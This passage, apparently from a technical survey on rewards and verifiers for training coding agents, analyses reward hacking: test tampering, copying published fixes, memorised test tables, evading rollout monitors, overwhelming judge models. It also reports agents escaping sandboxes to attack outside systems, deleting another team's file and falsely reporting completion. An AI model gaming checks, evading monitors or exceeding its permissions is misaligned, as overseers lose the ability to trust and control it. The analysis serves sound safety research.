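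The team also sorted tasks by how often an internal Qwen model solved them, and the judge rated a much larger share of the never-solved tasks as poor. Dropping never-solved tasks, as Golubev and colleagues did, probably removes many broken ones, but it also throws out sound tasks that are too hard for now. Seeking out the tasks with the lowest pass rates would fill the training set with broken ones. A quality check lets a trainer keep sound but hard tasks for later and remove broken ones, such as the one that depends on a private Slack channel.

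The Qwen team's model improved more on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro when trained on the filtered tasks than on the unfiltered ones. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified were about the same either way. The team shows training curves for one internal model, so the benefit for other models could be larger or smaller.

### When the shortcut earns the credit

An agent can get the reward on a sound task without doing the work. This is called reward hacking, and *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special kind of false positive in which the agent actively exploits a leak or a weakness. For example, the agent might alter the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs, or find the published fix and copy it.

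When an agent copies a fix, the final patch is correct and should pass. The problem is how the agent got it, which a reward computed from the final code can't reflect. Suppose two of the eight clock-change rollouts pass. In one, the agent traces the error to the helper, while in the other it finds the maintainer's published fix at turn 5 and pastes it in. Every turn in both rollouts gets +0.75, including the search that found the fix.

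More precise credit assignment would make this worse. The value was 0.30 at the prompt and rises to nearly 1 once the agent finds the published fix, so the exact advantage of the successful search is about +0.70, by far the largest in the rollout. A perfect credit assignment method would reinforce that search more efficiently than GRPO does. Experiments on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters have also found that finer credit assignment doesn't eliminate reward hacking. Fixing the problem requires changing either the reward or the environment.

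The Qwen team had already hardened its environments by deleting the repository history that came after each fix and cutting off network access where the task didn't need it. It then reviewed a Qwen-Turbo model's rollouts for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Overall, 60.0% of rollouts passed. Rollouts fitted to the visible tests made up 30.0% of the total, and 51.6% of them passed. Only 41.5% of rollouts that tampered with the testing setup passed. Rollouts that retrieved a ready-made solution made up just 4.3% of the total, but 72.3% of them passed.

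The team concludes that hardening made the shortcuts built into the environment less effective, while searching for a solution still helped. The conclusion about searching is plausible, but the one about shortcuts is less certain because these pass rates mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent normally passes 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and tampers only on hard tasks, where tampering raises its pass rate to 40%. Across equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, tampering would appear to lower the pass rate. But GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, and within each hard task the rollouts that tampered would pass four times as often as those that didn't, so training would reinforce tampering.

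### Watching how the agent got there

The team responded by monitoring the whole rollout during training, because a shortcut can take several turns that each look harmless. The monitor records the agent's commands, network access, file edits and use of the version history, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the training system applies a token-level penalty, so passing the tests that way no longer earns the full reward.

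The list grows as the agent changes. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent rollouts, mainly those that passed or triggered the monitor, and looks for new shortcuts. Recurring patterns go on the list for the next round of training. A fixed list would soon be out of date, since the penalty gives the agent a reason to find shortcuts that aren't on it.

The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor. A pass is "hacked" if the rollout also triggered the monitor and "clean" if it didn't. The table gives the results for both models, and its first column combines hacked and clean passes.

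| Benchmark | All passes | Hacked passes | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% → 65.7% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% → 67.2% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% → 50.4% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% → 61.1% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 40.2% → 60.5% |

On average, hacked passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell by nearly eight percentage points, so the monitored model would have looked worse to anyone who saw only the test results.

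The monitor that penalized the agent in training also decides which passes count as clean, so these figures need some care. An agent can lower its measured hacking rate by giving up shortcuts or by switching to ones the monitor doesn't recognise, and passes that use unrecognised shortcuts would count as clean. The monitored model's 60.5% is therefore an upper limit on its honest passes, unless the monitor also flags some honest passes as hacks. That could happen, since checking whether someone has already fixed a bug is a legitimate part of ordinary programming.

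The rise in clean passes also overstates how much better the agent became at fixing bugs, because some of the 28.57% of rollouts that passed with a flagged shortcut would have passed without it. Without shortcuts, the unmonitored model's pass rate would have been between about 40%, if none of those rollouts would still have passed, and about 69%, if all of them would have. The top of that range is higher than the monitored model's rate, and we can't tell from the results alone where in the range the true figure lay.

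The results show a large change in behaviour. In the unmonitored run, the test pass rate could stay high while clean passes fell sharply late in training, as one would expect if the agent was looking up fixes instead of debugging. Such an agent is of little use for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. A fairer test of ability would run both models where the known shortcuts can't work, or have people audit a sample of the clean passes.

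### Synthetic tasks and larger programs

Pull requests have a weakness as training tasks because their solutions already exist somewhere. Cursor had the same problem with tasks it made itself. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For one type of task, an agent started with a working codebase and a large set of tests, then deleted a feature while keeping the rest of the code working. Composer had to rebuild the feature, with the original tests as the reward.

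As Composer became more capable, it learned to recover missing details of deleted features from leftover files and compiled code. Cursor found these workarounds with agents that monitored the training runs. A weaker model might have had to write the features again, so an environment that is safe for an early version of a model may become exploitable as the model improves.

The risk also grows with program size. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent could see a specification and tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test runs a query that does both.

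The measure of reward hacking is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

All the models scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their hidden test scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies that Zhao and colleagues tried. Weaker models had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 above 25,000 lines, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size was a rough predictor ($R^2 = 0.21$). More attempts didn't reliably close the gap and often widened it in the most severe cases.

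"Reward hacking" is a loose label for these results. One agent plainly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. Other agents built each feature properly but failed to connect them. That might be an honest failure to design a large program, and $\Delta$ can't distinguish it from deceit. The difference matters less for training, because a reward based on the visible tests would reinforce both. The best-supported finding is that tests of single features overestimate the quality of large programs, often by a great deal. When no fixed test suite covers the specification, the Qwen team uses an evaluating agent instead.

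### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking can affect a model's behavior beyond the tasks on which the model learned it. For *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding environments where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research.

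Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks. Changing the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward and the behaviour it reinforced were the same with either prompt, which suggests that the spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour depends partly on how the model interprets its cheating.

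Later evidence makes it more plausible that the same thing would happen in a normal training run, where researchers do not supply the information about cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before the training. It seemed well behaved in tests that offered no obvious score to pursue, so an ordinary safety check could easily have missed the problem.

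Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Faisal reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. After security incidents with its own models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance. It has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

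Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If a training system lets agents read one another's work, cheating could therefore fill its rollouts before the first weight update, and any of those rollouts that passed would earn a reward.

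### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Faisal lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each, and the older Claude Opus 5 at 14.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

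The uncertainty is large enough that small differences may not be real. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty can't explain the gap between 1% and 60%, so training, or at least something the developers control, must make a large difference. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than passing tests by a shortcut, so these rates aren't comparable with the Qwen team's figures for hacked passes. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

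Cheating rates also depend on how much the task encourages cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, which tend to be hard and have a definite score. Severe cases seem to be less common in everyday use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), at the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent that had to convert a set of integration tests deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then reported the conversion as complete.

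## Review by another agent as the reward

Test suites work as a reward when someone has already written down in code what the finished work should do, but for many tasks nobody has. A user who asks for a complete library from a short description says what it should do and leaves the files and internal functions to the agent. Covering every feature and corner case could take hundreds of tests. A web page can load without an error and still have overlapping text or a menu that never opens. Tests also miss differences in quality. *The Verification Horizon* notes that a fix for the root cause and a workaround that hides the symptom can pass the same suite. In the clock-change task, a patch that adjusts the weekly totals twice a year might pass both new tests while every other caller of the faulty helper still gets the wrong time.

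Asking the agent to check its own work helps little. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, an agent repeatedly audited its own patches for SWE-bench Verified, but between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. Repeated auditing solved 36.8% of the tasks, while independent retries solved 44.2% in fewer total steps. Trainers therefore use another language model as the reviewer. Some reviewers score individual steps, but most judge the finished attempt.

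### Judging a rollout without running the code

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reviewer that reads the entire rollout and the final patch, then answers yes or no to the question of whether the agent resolved the request. It never runs anything. The score is the probability it gives to "yes" as a share of the two answers:

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

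For training data, they ran two Qwen coding models and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks from four public collections. This produced more than 400,000 rollouts, of which about 100,000 were usable. They labeled the rollouts using the tasks' own tests and dropped tasks that no rollout had solved. The reviewer is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of which are active per token.

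When the reviewer picked the best of 32 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, the smaller Qwen model's score rose from 51.6% to 62.0% and the larger one's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Part of this gain came from the reviewer's long context window. Only 12.5% of the rollouts fit in a window of 32,000 tokens, the usual size for earlier reviewers of this kind. Widening it to 256,000 tokens raised the score of the selected patches from 67.4% to 74.4%.

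For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added the reviewer's score to the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if they fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the rollout is unfinished} \end{cases}$$

Because $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a rollout that passes never gets a lower reward than one that fails. The reviewer's score only changes the ranking among rollouts with the same test result. Suppose all eight attempts at the clock-change bug fail, but one of them found the faulty helper and got a sign wrong. If the reward came from tests alone, all eight advantages would be zero. If the reviewer gives that attempt 0.4 and the others 0.1, its advantage is about +0.26 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.04.

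A 30-billion-parameter agent trained with the combined reward scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained with tests alone. The difference is only 15 of 500 tasks, but the combined reward also beat tests alone on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points each. Training on the reviewer's score alone gave faster early progress but weaker results later. On the four other benchmarks, the reviewer's score alone roughly matched tests alone, which is encouraging for repositories without usable tests.

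Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a reviewer that writes an analysis before its verdict. They started from an open dataset of 258,000 rollouts, all by one Qwen model, and discarded those that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no patch. Training had two stages:

1. For 10,390 rollouts, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and wrote down what each did, which mistakes it made and why it succeeded or failed. The reviewer learned to imitate these analyses, rewritten so that each covers a single rollout.
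2. On the remaining training rollouts, about ten times as many, the reviewer wrote its own analyses. It earned +1 when its verdict matched the tests and −1 otherwise.

The reviewer's accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 57% to 66% after imitation and to 78% after reinforcement learning. About 66% of the test rollouts had passed, so a reviewer that approved everything would also score 66%. The untrained model nearly did that, recognising only 51 of 14,704 failures. The final version caught 64% of failures and approved 85% of passes. On one of the three task collections, its accuracy was 62%, below the 68% it would have scored by approving everything.

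Hu and Chong leave its use as a reward to future work. Going by the error rates, a correct patch would receive an average reward of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.36. That difference is about half of what a perfect verifier would give, so by the earlier arithmetic, learning would need roughly four times as many rollouts.

They also balanced passes and failures in the second stage, which seems wise. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), 85% of the training candidates were wrong, so a judge rewarded only for its verdict could favour answering "wrong" without testing any code. That judge's validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%.

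Both SWE-RM and SWE-CRITIX were trained on test results. Shum and colleagues argue that a large and varied dataset lets a model learn despite noisy labels. That should hold for random errors, but not for errors that most test suites share. If tests rarely detect workarounds that hide a symptom, training on their results won't teach a reviewer to reject such workarounds. These reviewers can estimate whether code would pass tests in repositories that have none, but they aren't an obvious way to measure quality that tests don't capture.

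### Two reviewers that select equally well

*SWE-RM* compares two early versions of its reviewer, A and B. They were almost equally good at selecting among attempts, improving the choice by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they were used as rewards, training with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score in the group. Suppose a reviewer gives one correct patch 0.9, another correct patch 0.2, and six wrong patches 0.5 each. Selection succeeds because the highest-scoring patch is correct. But if the same scores are used as rewards and the group mean is subtracted, the other correct patch gets an advantage of −0.31, by far the largest penalty in the group, while each wrong patch gets only −0.01.

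Shum and colleagues propose two further measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. It was 0.095 lower for B than for A. Calibration is how well a score matches the actual chance of success, so that 70% of the rollouts scored 0.7 really pass. They measure it by sorting $n$ rollouts into ten bins by score and averaging the mismatch:

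$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{pass rate in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m \bigr|$$

This expected calibration error was about three times as large for B. In the main experiment, a third reviewer with poor AUC and calibration had a similarly harmful effect on training. The agent trained on its scores reached 15.0% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.3% for the agent trained only on the final SWE-RM's scores.

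The experiment can't show that calibration decides whether a reviewer works as a reward, because ranking, calibration and training data all got worse together. Reviewer A learned from 20,000 rollouts by several models on several task collections, with two passes for every failure. Reviewer B learned from 20,000 rollouts by Claude alone on one collection, with four failures for every pass. The third reviewer had only 5,000 examples.

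The theoretical case for calibration is also weaker for GRPO than Shum and colleagues suggest. They derive it for a policy gradient that uses the raw score as the reward, and say that it extends to GRPO, but GRPO subtracts the group average. A reviewer that scored every attempt 0.3 too high would therefore do no harm, despite being badly calibrated, because the excess cancels. The agent would also learn nothing from a perfectly calibrated reviewer that gave every attempt 0.30 when 30% of them pass. Calibration errors matter when they differ between attempts at the same task, for example if the reviewer overrates long rollouts. They also matter when the score is added to a test result, because the size of the score then counts.

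AUC has a related weakness. Shum and colleagues compute it over all 16,000 rollouts together, so a reviewer can get a high AUC partly by recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help it compare attempts at the same task. On the smaller Qwen model's rollouts, an older reviewer from SWE-Gym had an AUC of 0.776, nearly the same as SWE-RM's 0.783. Yet using the SWE-Gym reviewer to choose among attempts gave a success rate of 51.2%, no better than a single attempt. Its 32,000-token context window may explain much of this poor result.

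A cleaner experiment would train one agent on a reviewer's original scores and another on a distorted version that keeps their order but worsens their calibration. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that a reviewer's success at picking the best attempt is not enough to make it a good reward, and that anyone training an agent should also check how the reviewer ranks all the attempts at a task, preferably attempts by that agent.

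### Criteria written for one task

A single score from a trained model is hard to inspect. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) splits the review into two steps. First, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository for up to 30 turns and writes a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the task. GPT-5 then reads the task, the rubric and a patch, and marks each criterion as met or not. Neither model runs the patch.

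The criteria fall into four groups: whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they do what the issue asks, whether the patch avoids cheating and unrelated changes, and whether the code should behave correctly when it runs. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3 and a mark $s_i$ of 0 or 1, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

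For the clock-change bug, a shortened rubric might require the patch to use the time offset in force on the relevant date (weight 3), make the change in the conversion helper (2), leave existing tests intact (3) and add no dependencies (1). The patch submitted at turn 64 meets only the last two criteria, so it scores 4/9, or 0.44. Sonnet's actual rubrics have more than 20 criteria on average.

Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubric scores to choose among 16 patches that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model wrote for each task. Choosing at random solves 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and a perfect choice solves 65.6%. Choosing with rubrics solved 54.2%, compared with 50.2% for a model that judged each patch directly and 49.0% for tests written by an agent. Reviewing all 16 patches cost about $0.29 per task with rubrics and $0.52 with agent-written tests.

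Exploring the repository made the criteria more specific. For example, a criterion written without access to the code was a change to the code paths that handle relational operators, while the version written with access included the class that needed a new method. Removing access lowered the selection result by 4.0 points for one coding model and 1.4 for another.

The scores separated passing and failing patches well, with an AUC of 0.886 on rollouts by a general Qwen model. SWE-RM's AUC isn't comparable because it comes from stronger agents' rollouts. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing ones varied widely, often scoring around 0.4 to 0.5. That variation could be useful in reinforcement learning when every attempt fails the tests.

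Rubrics also caught some problems that tests missed. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the rubric criteria failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It judged 54% of these failed criteria useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case, and the other 46% of little use, for instance because they demanded one particular solution. These labels come from a model, so the exact split is uncertain, but a reward that is wrong in nearly half of its disagreements with the tests would be a poor replacement for them. The maintainers' patches averaged 0.82 under Sonnet's rubrics, losing points mainly for editing different places than the rubric specified.

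Raghavendra and colleagues tested selection only. Training adds a difficulty because a patch that does nothing can still earn points. An empty patch to the clock-change bug leaves the tests intact and adds no dependencies, so it scores 0.44, the same as the wrong patch. An attempt that came close to a fix but broke an existing test would score less than the empty patch. A trainer would have to require patches to meet those criteria before they could earn any points, instead of awarding points for meeting them.

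The rubric reviewer sees only the final patch, because earlier work found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a reviewer. SWE-RM and SWE-CRITIX read the whole rollout, which gives them more evidence about how the agent worked but also exposes them to the agent's mistakes. In the clock-change rollout, they would read a confident diagnosis followed by a passing test that rests on the same misunderstanding.

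### An evaluator for whole repositories

Judging code by reading it becomes less reliable as the work grows. *The Verification Horizon* describes an evaluator that the Qwen team built for complete projects written from a description. The evaluator works inside the generated repository, breaks the description into a checklist of requirements, and checks each one, partly with tests that it writes and runs itself. It returns the share of the checklist that passes and an overall score for the project. The overall score followed the real test results more closely in most of the comparisons.

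The team tested the evaluator on NL2Repo, a benchmark of 104 such projects with hidden test suites. Models from six families wrote the projects, and the team kept up to four versions of each, chosen to differ widely in how many tests they passed. A good evaluator should rank the versions in the same order as the hidden tests do.

The first evaluator, based on Qwen-Plus, often only read the code, and approved plausible work that was wrong. Telling it to run tests left other problems. It tested functions one at a time and gave good scores to projects that failed as a whole, for example because an import was broken. Sometimes it repaired the code before judging it. It also ran the project's own tests in place of independent ones, or explained away a failed test by deciding that the other behaviour was acceptable. And it used up its context by reading whole files when the interfaces would have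 been enough. The team changed the instructions after each discovery:

| Instruction added | Picks the best version | Average loss | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| Test the whole project end to end | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| Don't repair, reuse tests or make excuses | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| Read only what is needed | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| Long lists of rules and prohibited commands | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 |

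The average loss is the average difference in test score between the best version and the one the evaluator picked. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of versions that the evaluator ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly, counting only pairs with different test scores. A value of 0.473 means the evaluator is right about 74% of the time, if a tie in its ranking counts as half right.

The team concludes that moderately detailed instructions help and that too many overwhelm the model. The first claim is well supported, since τ rose with each of the first three additions. The evidence for the second is weaker. The longest instructions lowered the accuracy of the top pick but left τ almost unchanged, and with about a hundred projects, each percentage in the table has a standard error of nearly five points. The average loss didn't improve between the first row and the fourth, because the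 evaluator picked the best version more often but its remaining mistakes were larger on average.

The team compared four models as evaluators, using the fourth set of instructions. In the last column, "approved" means an overall score of at least 8, which the instructions define as a pass.

| Evaluator | Picks the best version | Kendall's τ | Average test score of approved projects (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
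| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.615 (139) |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.595 (129) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.610 (133) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.611 (118) |

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked best and was the most consistent from run to run, while Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about ten points. Even Opus's approval was far from a guarantee of correctness. The projects it approved passed only about 62% of their hidden tests on average, though some of those tests may check details that the description left open.

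The team then used an evaluator to choose training data. The team wrote descriptions of existing public repositories and had a strong in-house model build each project from its description. Simple rules removed empty and broken attempts, leaving 19,050 attempts. The same in-house model, acting as the evaluator, approved a little under half of them. A smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, was then trained to imitate the approved attempts. This procedure, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, uses no penalties or advantages because rejected attempts are left out of the training data.

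Before training, the smaller model scored 11.41 on the benchmark. Training it on 9,139 of the stronger model's attempts that the evaluator had approved raised the score to 23.52, while training on the same number of attempts chosen at random raised it to 21.61. Training on all 19,050 attempts raised it to 24.75 but took more computation. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating the stronger model, and selecting attempts with the evaluator added about two points over selecting the same number at random.

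Even those two points are uncertain, because scores varied considerably during training. The model trained on the full set scored 23.14, 21.15 and 24.75 at successive checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the model trained on the approved data scored slightly lower than the one trained on the random sample. Using one model both to write and to judge the projects may also have limited the benefit, since it is likely to misread a description the same way twice.

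This experiment shows that the evaluator can help filter data. The team did not try reinforcement learning with the evaluator's scores for whole repositories, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could learn from them that way.

### Operating a web page

The Qwen team used a reviewer as a reward in reinforcement learning for web pages. Its first judge was static and scored each page from its source code and screenshots, using a checklist that averaged about 26 items. Over 671 tasks, it ranked eight models in a similar order to human annotators, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. The model rankings average over hundreds of pages, which can hide a lot of error on each page, and reinforcement learning has to compare individual pages.

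A static judge also can't observe what happens after a click. It was instructed to verify dynamic behaviour from the code, where a function that opens a menu looks much the same whether or not the page ever calls it. More code therefore looked like more working features. During training, models learned to write longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, which raised their static-judge scores without a matching improvement in the pages.

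The interactive judge described in *The Verification Horizon* operates the page in three steps:

1. A planning model reads the task, the checklist and a description of the page's elements, then writes a full list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen and the changes to the page.
3. A judging model scores frames from the recording against the checklist, with the source code as additional evidence.

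Planning all the judge's actions in advance takes less compute than letting an agent decide after each click, and one early mistake can't lead to more mistakes. But the judge can't adapt if an unexpected dialog covers a button it planned to press.

Using the interactive judge as the reward led to higher test scores than two static alternatives, and code length stayed stable. Unused code adds little to a score that depends mainly on what the page does. The team also used the judge to pick the best of four pages for each task, then fine-tuned an intermediate Qwen model on those pages. That raised the model's result in human evaluation from 78 to 84 and its rating on an automatic benchmark from 1509 to 1545. The human result is more convincing because people had no part in choosing the training pages. Scoring the same recordings again could shift a model's automatic rating by more than 20 points.

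### Different demands of filtering and reinforcement learning

When a reviewer filters training data, approving a bad attempt is worse than rejecting a good one, because the model then learns to imitate a mistake. If the reviewer rejects three out of four good attempts but never approves a bad one, the trainer can generate more attempts and lose only computing time.

When fewer attempts are correct, a larger share of the reviewer's approvals are wrong. On SWE-CRITIX's own test set, where two thirds of attempts pass, 82% of its approvals were right. If it kept its average error rates on hard tasks where only 5% of attempts are correct, then out of 1,000 attempts it would approve about 43 of the 50 correct ones and 341 of the 950 wrong ones. Nearly nine in ten approved attempts would be wrong.

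A strict reviewer makes a good filter but a weak reward. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct and the reviewer approves only one, which is correct. That attempt gets an advantage of +0.875, while the other three correct attempts get −0.125, the same as the four wrong ones. On average the update still favours correct work, but only a quarter as strongly as it would with a perfect verifier.

*The Verification Horizon* sets two requirements for a reviewer in reinforcement learning. It must rank attempts correctly, because the ranking determines which of them training encourages. It must also spread its scores out. If it finds fault with everything and scores all eight attempts between 0.10 and 0.12, the advantages are close to zero and training stalls. Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this, because it amplifies the noise along with the real differences. *SWE-RM* used this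 division in training, so when every attempt in a group failed the tests, even tiny differences in the reviewer's scores produced full-sized advantages.

In the comparison of evaluators, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked projects much less accurately than Qwen 3.7 Plus, yet the projects it approved were slightly better on average. Either model could serve as a filter for training, but Qwen's more accurate rankings are a good reason to prefer it for computing a reward.

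Even the best τ in that comparison would probably be lower in reinforcement learning. The team deliberately chose project versions with widely different test scores, many of them written by different models. In GRPO, the attempts in a group come from one policy and are often similar, which makes them harder to rank.

Unlike a filter applied once, reinforcement learning also amplifies the reviewer's errors, because any feature that earns undeserved approval becomes more common with each update, as longer code did for web pages. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for general assistants, describes a similar case in which an agent trained against a judging model learned to put increasingly complex code into an action that should have contained an answer. The code overwhelmed the judge, which approved the result. Adding a check on the style of the answer stopped the exploit. Before training, a reviewer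 may have approved such answers only once in a thousand attempts, too rarely for a validation set to reveal the problem.

### Keeping the reviewer up to date

A fixed reviewer can become inadequate as the agent improves. Crude failures disappear, and the remaining attempts differ in subtler ways. With the same instructions, the reviewer may then give nearly every attempt a high score, which leaves the agent little to learn from. The agent also finds the cases that the reviewer gets wrong. *The Verification Horizon* predicts a cycle in which the reviewer guides the agent until the reviewer's scores saturate or the agent exploits them, and an improved reviewer then allows further progress.

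The best experimental support for this comes from tests. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) repaired faulty test environments during reinforcement learning, as the agent discovered new ways to exploit them. Over 20 controlled GRPO experiments, the repairs reduced cumulative reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of held-out tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Penalising suspicious attempts or filtering them out worked less well, as did repairing the tests only before training, because some weaknesses appeared only once the agent was good enough to find them.

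The same approach should help with reviewing agents, but a reviewer is harder to repair than a test. A trainer can put a changed test through the same before-and-after check as a new one. Changing a reviewer's instructions can affect its judgement on every task, and a rule added to improve it may make it worse, as with the Qwen team's longest set of rules. So the trainer needs to check each new version against attempts with known results, including recent ones by the current agent.

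Retraining on those attempts is another option. In *SWE-RM*, reviewers trained on a mixture of the judged model's own rollouts and Claude's had a higher AUC than reviewers trained on either alone, although they weren't always better at picking the best attempt. Retraining also requires fresh labels. Tests can supply them where they exist, but for whole projects and web pages, people usually have to judge a sample. Some systems instead train the coder and the reviewer together. This avoids a fixed reviewer, but the two can drift towards shared mistakes unless the reward depends on something outside the pair.

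## What a structured verdict contains and how it becomes a reward

GRPO uses one number per rollout, but a test suite or reviewing agent usually produces more, such as a list of failed tests, a marked checklist, an input that crashes the program, or a paragraph about what went wrong. A verdict with several such parts is a structured verdict. Turning it into a reward requires deciding which parts to include and how much weight to give each one.

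For the patch the agent submitted at turn 64 of the clock-change task, the main forms might look like this:

| Form | Verdict on the patch |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail |
| Score | 0.44 |
| Checklist | Older tests intact: yes. No new dependencies: yes. Change made in the helper: no. Correct offset for each date: no. |
| Decision with evidence | Fail: noon on the day the clocks change converts to a time one hour off |
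| Written diagnosis | The helper applies Monday's offset to the whole week. The report module, which the patch edits, was correct. |

A score can separate attempts that all fail if it measures the right thing. The share of tests passed would not separate the clock-change patch, which passes 210 of the 212 tests, from an empty patch, because both would score 0.99. A checklist shows which requirements a patch misses. Evidence is easy to check because a program can run the conversion and confirm the wrong result. A diagnosis helps most with repairing the patch, but no program can directly confirm that its explanation is right.

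### How many bits a verdict carries

Information theory measures the content of a verdict in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question is worth one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one of them is more likely. For a pass-or-fail result with pass rate $p$, the average content is the entropy:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result carries the most information, 1 bit, when the pass rate is 50%. At a 2% pass rate it carries about 0.14 bits on average, because the result is almost always a failure. Eight attempts at that rate yield about 1.1 bits in total, compared with 8 bits at a 50% pass rate.

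Verifier errors reduce this further. If half of all attempts are correct and the verifier errs 10% of the time, its verdict carries $1 - H(0.1)$, or about 0.53 bits, of information about the true result. If only 2% of attempts are correct, the same error rate leaves about 0.05 bits, since roughly 84% of the reported passes would be false.

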